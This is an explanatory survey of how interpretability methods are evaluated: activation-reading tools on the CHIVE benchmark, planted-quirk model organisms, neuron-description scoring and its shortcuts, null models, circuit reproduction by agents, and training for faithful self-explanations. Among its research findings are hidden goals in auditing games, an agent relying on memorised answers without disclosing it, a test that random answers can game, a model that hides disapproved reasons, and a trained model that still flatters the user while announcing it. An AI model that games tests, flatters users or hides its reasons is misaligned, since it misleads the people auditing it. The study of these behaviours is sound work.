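In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1, then adds min. With max at 10 and min at 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the two numbers a and b and changed nothing else. The original names seem to have caused the mistake.

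Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim, for example that renaming the two numbers would change the mistake's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. The gap helps because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If a behaviour occurs half the time both before and after an edit, the standard error of the measured change is about 13 points. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the agent thought were worth trying.

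Each investigation produced up to two true and two false claims. For Gemma 3 27B, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims without a concrete cause, balanced the true and false ones, and removed edits whose effects they couldn't reproduce or that changed several things at once. This left 1,294. This filtering could have favoured one kind of explanation, but the main result was the same without it.

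The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a claim, but not the results of the edits, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the comparison conditions, it could also use one of three tools that read the subject model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary prose. The third is a sparse autoencoder, which Poché and colleagues also tested.

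The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B with three readers. The score is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the reader had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
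| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the readers, and two tools made Gemini much worse. The tools didn't help with the other subject model, Qwen 3 8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues also tried several settings on the same 1,294 claims. Choosing the best setting on the same claims used to score it would normally exaggerate a tool's benefit, but even the best was only 0.004 above the baseline. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings did no better.

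### Why reading activations didn't help

The readers did use the tools. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but the descriptions that Opus looked at stated that the first caused the second for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints added almost nothing, because the reader could already find most of the same clues in the conversation.

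The autoencoder's descriptions can mislead Opus. In one test, Gemma had access to software tools for the streaming site Twitch, and a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and when the agent changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing xqc. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, Opus had slightly favored the right answer.

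Karvonen and colleagues give several possible reasons for the lack of uplift. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, or may contain it in a form that current tools miss. The readers may also need better instructions. The test can't show how much improvement was possible, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edited prompt. It also excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

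### Why the tools had helped before

Karvonen and colleagues report that similar tools for reading activations clearly helped in several earlier studies that used "auditing games". In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret goal, and an AI agent tries to discover it.

They suggest that planted quirks are easier to find because they introduce something that doesn't fit the context. For example, one group of models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. A successful strategy was to read the activations at the start of the model's reply and look for concepts that appeared nowhere in the conversation. In the xqc example, by contrast, the cause was already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

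The planted-rule results support this explanation. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens didn't help with Zhong and colleagues' models, which suggests that planting a rule isn't enough to make behaviour easy to read. All ten fields were visible in every input, so no unfamiliar concept revealed the rule. The reader had to work out which fields mattered, much as in CHIVE. Tools that read activations therefore seem better at revealing something absent from the prompt than at identifying which visible detail affected the model's behaviour.

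One of CHIVE's few successes fits the same pattern. A user had pasted in decompiled code, and Gemma wrongly explained an odd expression as a trick to prevent "compiler optimizations". The reader first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and never decompiled code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised a false association. The reader switched to this explanation and answered correctly.

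Some earlier successes may also have lacked a strong enough baseline. The researchers who introduced the natural-language autoencoder reported that it helped them find the causes of four strange behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues gave only descriptions of the behaviours to two older Claude models, whose training data predated that work. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoder may still have helped to choose between the guesses, but a capable reader could often have thought of the cause without it.

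The two 2026 studies of tools disagree less than they seem to, because Zhong and colleagues found uplift only from gradients, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test. Gradients might help with CHIVE's claims, because they measure how a response depends on the prompt. But they might not, because they estimate the effect of tiny changes, while CHIVE's edits replace whole words or remove instructions.

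### Are planted-rule models realistic?

Results from planted-rule models may not apply to ordinary models if the training that plants the rule damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (October 2026) investigated this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have trained to show a particular behaviour, named by analogy with laboratory mice.

Wang and colleagues examined 80 of Zhong and colleagues' car-buying models, all from the group that had learned to answer only yes or no. The training had affected more than car-buying. On a test of general conversation, the models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma. A language model acting as judge could tell their reasoning on maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to explain a decision, one of the models produced nothing.

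Zhong and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Wang and colleagues planted the same 80 rules with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. The new models followed their rules equally well but stayed closer to the original model. The judge could now recognise their reasoning only 53% to 58% of the time.

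Damage to the models seems to affect how well some tools work. After retraining, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Changes in the four measures of damage explained 25% of the variation in how much its accuracy changed, beyond what tree depth explained. Damage may therefore partly account for the logit lens's poor results in the original study, but the evidence is only a correlation, and most of the other tools showed no clear link.

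The gradient results are harder to judge. Relevance patching tended to do worse on the models whose conversation had recovered most, which might mean that the damage had improved its results. But the overall link between its results and the four measures was not statistically significant after correcting for testing nine tools.

Making a model more natural also doesn't always make its quirks easier to find. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with planted biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. A tool that translates activations into words revealed more about this racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that were better at conversation. A tool's success on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how it will do on another.

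Single runs are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues ran relevance patching five times on one model with a tree of depth three. The reader wrote a different rule almost every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Zhong and colleagues' averages are much steadier because each covers 240 models, but a tester with only one model would need to repeat the whole procedure several times.

Testers can reduce the damage from planting. Besides preference training, Wang and colleagues recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones:

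blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The model keeps everything it learned when q is 1 and returns to the original when q is 0. In a model that had learned to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, but at 0.6 or below the bias became too weak to use. Blending also moved the model's medical accuracy and reasoning back towards the original's. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data, a common remedy, made the medical models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's.

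Damage of this kind can't explain the lack of uplift in Karvonen and colleagues' study, because their two subject models were ordinary released versions with nothing planted in them. It also can't explain why their readers did so well without tools. Opus judged almost three quarters of the claims correctly from the conversation alone, so a useful tool would have to provide information that such a reader can't already infer.

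## Testing explanations of a network's internal parts

Testers can also check a description of a single component inside a network. The reader uses the description to predict when that component will be active, rather than what the network will output.

The component is usually a neuron or a feature. A neuron is a single unit that produces one number, its activation, for each token of a text. A sparse autoencoder breaks up a layer's activity into pieces called features, each of which also has an activation for each token. Networks have too many neurons and features for people to describe by hand, so researchers give a language model the snippets of text in which a component was most active and have it describe what they have in common, such as "words for vehicles".

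### Predicting activity

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the original scoring method, called simulation, in 2023. A language model reads the description and predicts the component's activation for every token in a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the texts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activity, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows an invented neuron and two possible descriptions.

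| | She | parked | the | red | car | outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "words for vehicles" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "colours" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The first description misses the weak response to "parked" but still scores 0.97, because strong activations dominate the correlation. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so predicting 1 for "car" instead of 10 would give the same score.

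Predicting every token is expensive, so many researchers use two cheaper tests by Paulo and colleagues. In detection, the reader sees a snippet and decides whether the component is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the snippet has some tokens marked, and the reader decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Testers often report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active snippets accepted + share of inactive snippets rejected)

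If a test has 20 active snippets and five inactive ones, a reader that labels every snippet active is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### Features of random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing that explanations of its features could reveal. Yet in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that such explanations can score about as well as explanations of a trained network's features.

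Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and on altered copies of those models. In one copy, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. A second copy kept the embeddings, the trained lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised everything else. The third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on random input, generating new numbers each time a token appeared.

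Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama-3.1-70B both to write the descriptions and to perform the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the results for the trained network and its randomised copies overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider for the smallest models.

A random network can produce such features because it still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. For instance, one feature in the untrained copy of the largest model was active on the word "papers", and its description was about that word. The description is correct and makes the feature easy to predict, but it describes the input rather than anything the network has learned.

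Heap and colleagues could tell the trained and random networks apart by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained network, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these also had accurate descriptions. The researchers claim that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found anything interesting, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

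### Shortcuts in the test items

A scorer can also pass a badly built test without the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. In an active snippet, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's highest. In an inactive snippet, it marks as many tokens as the feature activates in an average active snippet, rounded up. Many of those activations fall below the 30% threshold, so inactive snippets get more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active snippets.

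A simple rule can exploit this by answering no whenever a snippet has the same number of marks as inactive snippets. On 1,001 tests of 500 features from the small language model GPT-2, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally took the tests. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.

Using the rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive snippets carry. A second rule doesn't need that number and rejects the snippets with the most marks in each test. It scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of tests for a newer model, Gemma, the first rule again scored much higher than the language models, but the result for the second was unclear.

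Chen found shortcuts in simulation tests too. Neuronpedia cuts its snippets around the point of highest activity, so 91% of active snippets peak on the middle token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.73 without using any description.

Another shortcut becomes possible when a test mixes texts in which a component is very active with random texts. Suppose the test with the invented neuron includes a second six-word sentence in which the neuron is never active. A reader who predicts 1 for every word of the first sentence and 0 for every word of the second scores 0.37 without knowing which word the neuron responds to. In OpenAI's published tests, a rule that used only each text's average activation would have scored 0.288, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the descriptions.

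The existence of these shortcuts doesn't prove that the language models used them. When Chen gave inactive snippets the same pattern of marks as active ones, the first rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the score of one of the original readers, Llama-3.1-70B, hardly changed. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the position of the marks, since it accepted active snippets 24 points less often when the middle token was unmarked. There was no evidence that the shortcuts changed the ranking of features, but the check was weak, since it never detected a shortcut that Chen had planted in 200 trials.

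Giving the reader the wrong description tests more directly whether it uses the descriptions. Chen did this for 49 features with snippets cut at random positions. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both readers were clearly using the descriptions on these snippets.

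Chen recommends four checks:

1. Report the best score that any rule achieves without the description, next to the reader's own score.
2. Cut the snippets at random positions, and keep the special token that marks the start of a text. Without that token, recomputed activations barely matched the stored ones.
3. Mark inactive snippets in the same pattern as active ones.
4. For simulation scores, report how much comes from finding the right tokens within each text.

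In one of Chen's own results, Jev beat GPT-4 on OpenAI's tests by 0.037. The fourth check shows that 0.027 of that lead came from telling active texts from inactive ones and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens.

### Comparing results with a null model

Random networks and shuffled descriptions are null models, which show what score a method produces when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test every claim about a network's internals against a null model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

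To test a finding about a network, the paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on B random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random versions match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 versions, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the input words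 and survives a pass through random layers.

What a test can show depends on the choice of null model. In a third experiment, researchers used probes to predict the location of places from their names in a small Pythia model. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so the network builds a representation of location, but much of it was already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would not have shown how much they contributed.

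Some null models need no retraining and little computation. Testers can make them by shuffling the labels, randomising a single block of layers or randomly rotating the activations.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent tests each description of a feature on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, then revises the description. This can correct mistakes. For example, the agent found that a feature that had been described as responding to technical troubleshooting actually responded to informal French. The revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

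The agent made up to four revisions, and the original description had to beat all of them. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time by chance, so the win rates don't show that revising improved the average description. The agent also revised the descriptions using the same measures that were used to score them. A fair comparison would need new texts and a single final revision chosen beforehand.

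Null models don't help when several explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two components, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. When testers switch off one component, the other still gives the right output, so an explanation that mentions only A passes, and so does one that mentions only B. To find the mistake, testers have to force one component to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which an explanation that leaves out the forced component can't predict.

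### Using published circuits as the answer key

A circuit is a group of components that work together to carry out a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. In one well-known task, a network must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads in its circuit detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the end.

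Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an AI agent could reproduce six published analyses of circuits like this one. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in each circuit and 20 example prompts. The agent proposed and tested explanations for each component. It could look at which words a head attended to, use the logit lens, or replace a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with the same function, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one from the published analysis.

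The explanations matched the published ones fairly well, though rarely perfectly. A simpler system that saw one fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well. The published analyses divide their circuits into only two to seven groups, and agreement is easier to reach when there are fewer groups. In the task with two groups, GPT-5 could have matched half the explanations by guessing at random.

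Haklay and colleagues then found problems with the answer key. One published analysis describes a head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for the prompts in the original study, but an agent that gives a different one isn't clearly wrong. In another circuit, several heads labelled as fetching the contents of a box didn't consistently do so.

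Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for the "Mary and John" task without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their functions. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and usually avoided the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit. For other circuits, Claude could guess a plausible answer from the task alone, much as readers can predict a network's output from prior knowledge.

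### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the results of its experiments:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 80%, and shuffling moves that 80% to "teapot". At α = 0.5, both words get about 40%. At α = 0.7, "Mary" gets 24% and "teapot" gets 56%. At α = 1, only the shuffled result is left.

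Both systems performed well until α reached about 0.7, then got much worse. The drop shows that they were using the experimental evidence, since noise would not have affected an agent that only recited the paper. But memory may still have helped, because an agent that already knows the answer can recognise it in noisy results. This may be why moderate noise had so little effect. However, an agent with no memory of the paper might also tolerate moderate noise, because real patterns recur from prompt to prompt and shuffled ones don't.

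Testers could separate these possibilities by repeating the experiment on an unpublished circuit. The score at α = 1 is also a useful baseline, because the agent then has no real evidence and can only remember or guess.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

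distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities for the next token change. It is zero if they stay the same.

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, let w be the average distance to the other heads in its group and b the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is (b − w) / max(w, b). If w is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads for five of the six circuits, with the agent's mean and best results from repeated runs.

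| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones in every task, which suggests the measure detects something real. The agent's groups also beat random ones on average, but usually did worse than the published groups. Its best runs beat the published groups in three tasks, although picking the best of many runs exaggerates the agent's ability. In four of the five tasks, runs with higher silhouette scores tended to produce groups that matched the published ones more closely. In the Pythia task, the silhouette score and the match were almost unrelated.

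This measure does not use memorised answers as its standard, but it tests only how the agent groups the heads. If the agent sorted every head correctly but described each group wrongly, the wrong descriptions would not lower its score. Testers would still have to check the descriptions, for instance by using them to predict what each head will attend to in new prompts. The measure also applies only to attention heads. A swap may fail for reasons unrelated to a head's job, since two heads in different layers, for example, may do the same thing with differently encoded inputs.

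### Are single neurons understandable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that explaining a network's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

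In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, but the two projects used different models and methods, so comparing the figures doesn't measure how much neurons have changed. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

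*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well descriptions of neurons predict their activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sections, called experts, for each token. A language model that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with predicted ones, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify a real trigger, because the new texts weren't among those used to write the descriptions.

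Random passages are easy to reject, which makes the 95% less impressive. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado. The description "places in America" would probably score well too, since few random passages mention any American place. Passages about Utah and Texas would be a better test.

Strong activations are also rare in ordinary text, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose a neuron is active in 10 of 1,000 passages, and the reader misjudges 5% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. The reader correctly flags about 10 passages and wrongly flags about 50, so only about one in six flagged passages activates the neuron.

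A neuron's triggers can also give the wrong idea of what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the network more likely to produce "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts seem unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs instead, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Activity-prediction scores miss this regularity because they test only what triggers a neuron.

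In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text. They selected neurons by their triggers and outputs, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on such examples.

All of these results depend on the texts that researchers use. A neuron that responds only to Colorado in news articles may respond to something else in computer code. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that this matters most for safety, because people want explanations to help them anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on five kinds of text:

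- new patterns that the network has to learn from the prompt
- gibberish
- strange tokens that make models behave oddly
- system prompts and other documents that get special emphasis in training
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

All five would make good held-out tests. The post also proposes checking that an explanation gives some uplift over just reading the prompt.

The choice of network also affects how many neurons a reader must understand. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the model's selected experts raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 38% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 22%. The largest still needed about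 twenty times as many neurons in total because it has so many more, so a reader would have far more descriptions to combine even if each one were accurate.

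## Explanations trained or designed to pass

Some tabular models passed their development tests by reciting answers. Language models write their own explanations, so researchers can train them directly on a score for those explanations. In the experiments so far, this training has made models much better at disclosing the kinds of influence it covered, but has helped much less with other kinds. A higher score also means less when a model can easily earn it without explaining anything.

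### A test that random answers can pass

In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the Counterfactual Test, in which a tester inserts a word into a question. If the model's answer changes, its new explanation should mention the word. In one case, the language model Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a text about an older man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. It answered that the text left this open. When the tester described a building in the scene as "greyish", the model answered that the man was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. The model's overall score is

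score = changed answers whose explanation mentions the inserted word / all changed answers

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, define what it means to game such a test. A test is α-gameable if some model can score at least α, over unlimited examples, even though its mentions of inserted words are statistically independent of whether those words changed its answers. They prove that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable by describing a model that gets full marks:

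1. The model picks every answer at random. If there are three possible answers, its answer will change after two thirds of the insertions by luck alone.
2. As its explanation, the model repeats the whole input, including the inserted word.
3. Every explanation therefore mentions the inserted word, so the score is 1.
4. Since the model mentions every word every time, its explanations contain no information about which words mattered. The mentions are independent of the changes, as the definition requires.

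The test fails because it ignores insertions that made no difference. Siegel and colleagues recommend a score called phi-CCT, which is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

phi-CCT = √k·(h − f) / √((h·k + f)·((1 − h)·k + 1 − f))

Here h is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, f is the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and k is the number of influential words divided by the number of uninfluential ones. A model that repeats everything mentions both kinds equally often, so it gets no credit. A model whose mentions are independent of the changes cannot average above zero in the long run.

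The score still depends on which words the testers insert. Suppose a model's explanations mention 60% of influential words and 10% of uninfluential ones. By our calculation, it scores 0.52 if half of the insertions change the answer, but only 0.19 if 1.4% do, which was the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on one dataset. For models that can write explanations of different lengths, Siegel and colleagues recommend a second score, F-AUROC. They ask the model for shorter and longer explanations, plot h against f for each, and measure the area under the curve. The area ranges from 0.5 to 1, and in this example it is 0.75 no matter how rare the influential words are.

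Both scores count any appearance of the inserted word as a mention, even in "greyish had no effect on my answer", and neither checks whether the explanation makes sense. A model could also exploit this by listing only adjectives and adverbs, because the testers insert nothing else. The most important gap for safety is that a model could learn to hide only the reasons people would disapprove of. Among the 75 models that Siegel and colleagues tested, larger ones scored better, but the test used everyday common-sense questions, where a capable model's real reasons are probably the ones people would expect.

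### Training on the corrected score

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned phi-CCT into a training reward for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions were influential, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would average 0.5.

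The researchers first tried a simpler method, training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from near zero to about 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when these models explained their decisions, they still often wrote that the word had no effect. Training on the reward did improve the explanations, raising their phi-CCT to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

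The researchers also used hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For these, the paper gives the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, after both kinds of training, so one pair may be a copying error. Training on one kind of insertion rarely helped with the other, except for Llama, which scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two signs of gaming: shorter explanations and copying from the prompt. A model that writes less has fewer chances to mention an uninfluential word by accident, and explanations did get shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Copying, measured as the share of an explanation's words that also appear in the prompt, did not rise noticeably in explanations that correctly mentioned an influential word, so the models had not learned the copying trick from the proof. Neither measure would detect a model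 that adds the right word to an invented reason.

A more serious problem is that Cheah and colleagues labelled each insertion as influential or not only once, before training. Training may change the model's decisions, and some of the improvement may come from those decisions moving towards the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the original model's decisions or the trained model's. If they use the original's, they don't measure how well the trained model explains its own decisions.

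### Planted hints and general questions

Training can also reward explanations for helping a reader predict the model's behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this for chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They added hints to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. A second language model read the hinted question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicted what the first model would answer without the hint.

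If the reader predicted wrongly, an untrained copy of the first model rewrote the chain of thought to state the hint's role. It had up to ten attempts to write a version that led the reader to predict correctly. Training then made the first model more likely to produce the successful versions and less likely to produce the misleading originals.

Hase and Potts measured the reader's success at spotting influential hints with

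G = √(share of influential hints detected × (1 − share of false alarms))

Like balanced accuracy, G doesn't reward a reader for always giving the more common answer. A reader who never suspects a hint has a G of zero.

Training raised G for the model gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of these datasets, the reader detected 12% of influential hints before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to six hints that the model had not seen in training. For another model, Qwen3-235B, describing the test without any training raised G by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

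The trained model still follows hints. In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and gave its own reasons. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, but wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it wasn't. The answer is just as sycophantic, but a reader can now see why the model gave it.

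Accuracy on general questions improved far less, by only about 2 points. For these, a language model wrote a related second question, for instance by changing "most" to "least", and the reader predicted the answer to it. On two of the four datasets, a reader who never saw the chain of thought improved as well, so the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict. On the other two, the accuracy gained from reading the chain of thought grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other. There was no gain on MMLU.

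One likely reason is that a planted hint makes it obvious what the model has to disclose. When Hase and Potts put the hint in the second question instead, the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it. It could only guess which hint to discuss, and a wrong guess didn't help the reader. General questions can change in many more ways.

Training worked less well on planted hints that argued against an option, for example by labelling it incorrect. Qwen3-235B learned the training examples perfectly, but G on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Training on planted hints did not help with general questions, or vice versa.

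This study makes length harder to interpret as a sign of gaming. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the average chain of thought grew from 137 to 187 words, while the explanations in the experiment by Cheah and colleagues shrank. The rewards probably explain the difference, since a longer text can give a reader more to work with but also has more chances to mention an uninfluential word. With rewriting, length hardly changed and G on unfamiliar hints was higher, at 81% rather than about 67%, so the extra words weren't necessary.

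A model can also raise its score by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations. Hase and Potts gave five times the normal weight to chains of thought that corrected a reader's mistake. These corrections usually occurred when a hint had changed the model's answer. They found that larger weights could make the model follow hints more often. Testers should therefore report how often hints change the model's answers before and after training, as well as how often the model discloses the hints' influence.

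### Predicting an effect and explaining it

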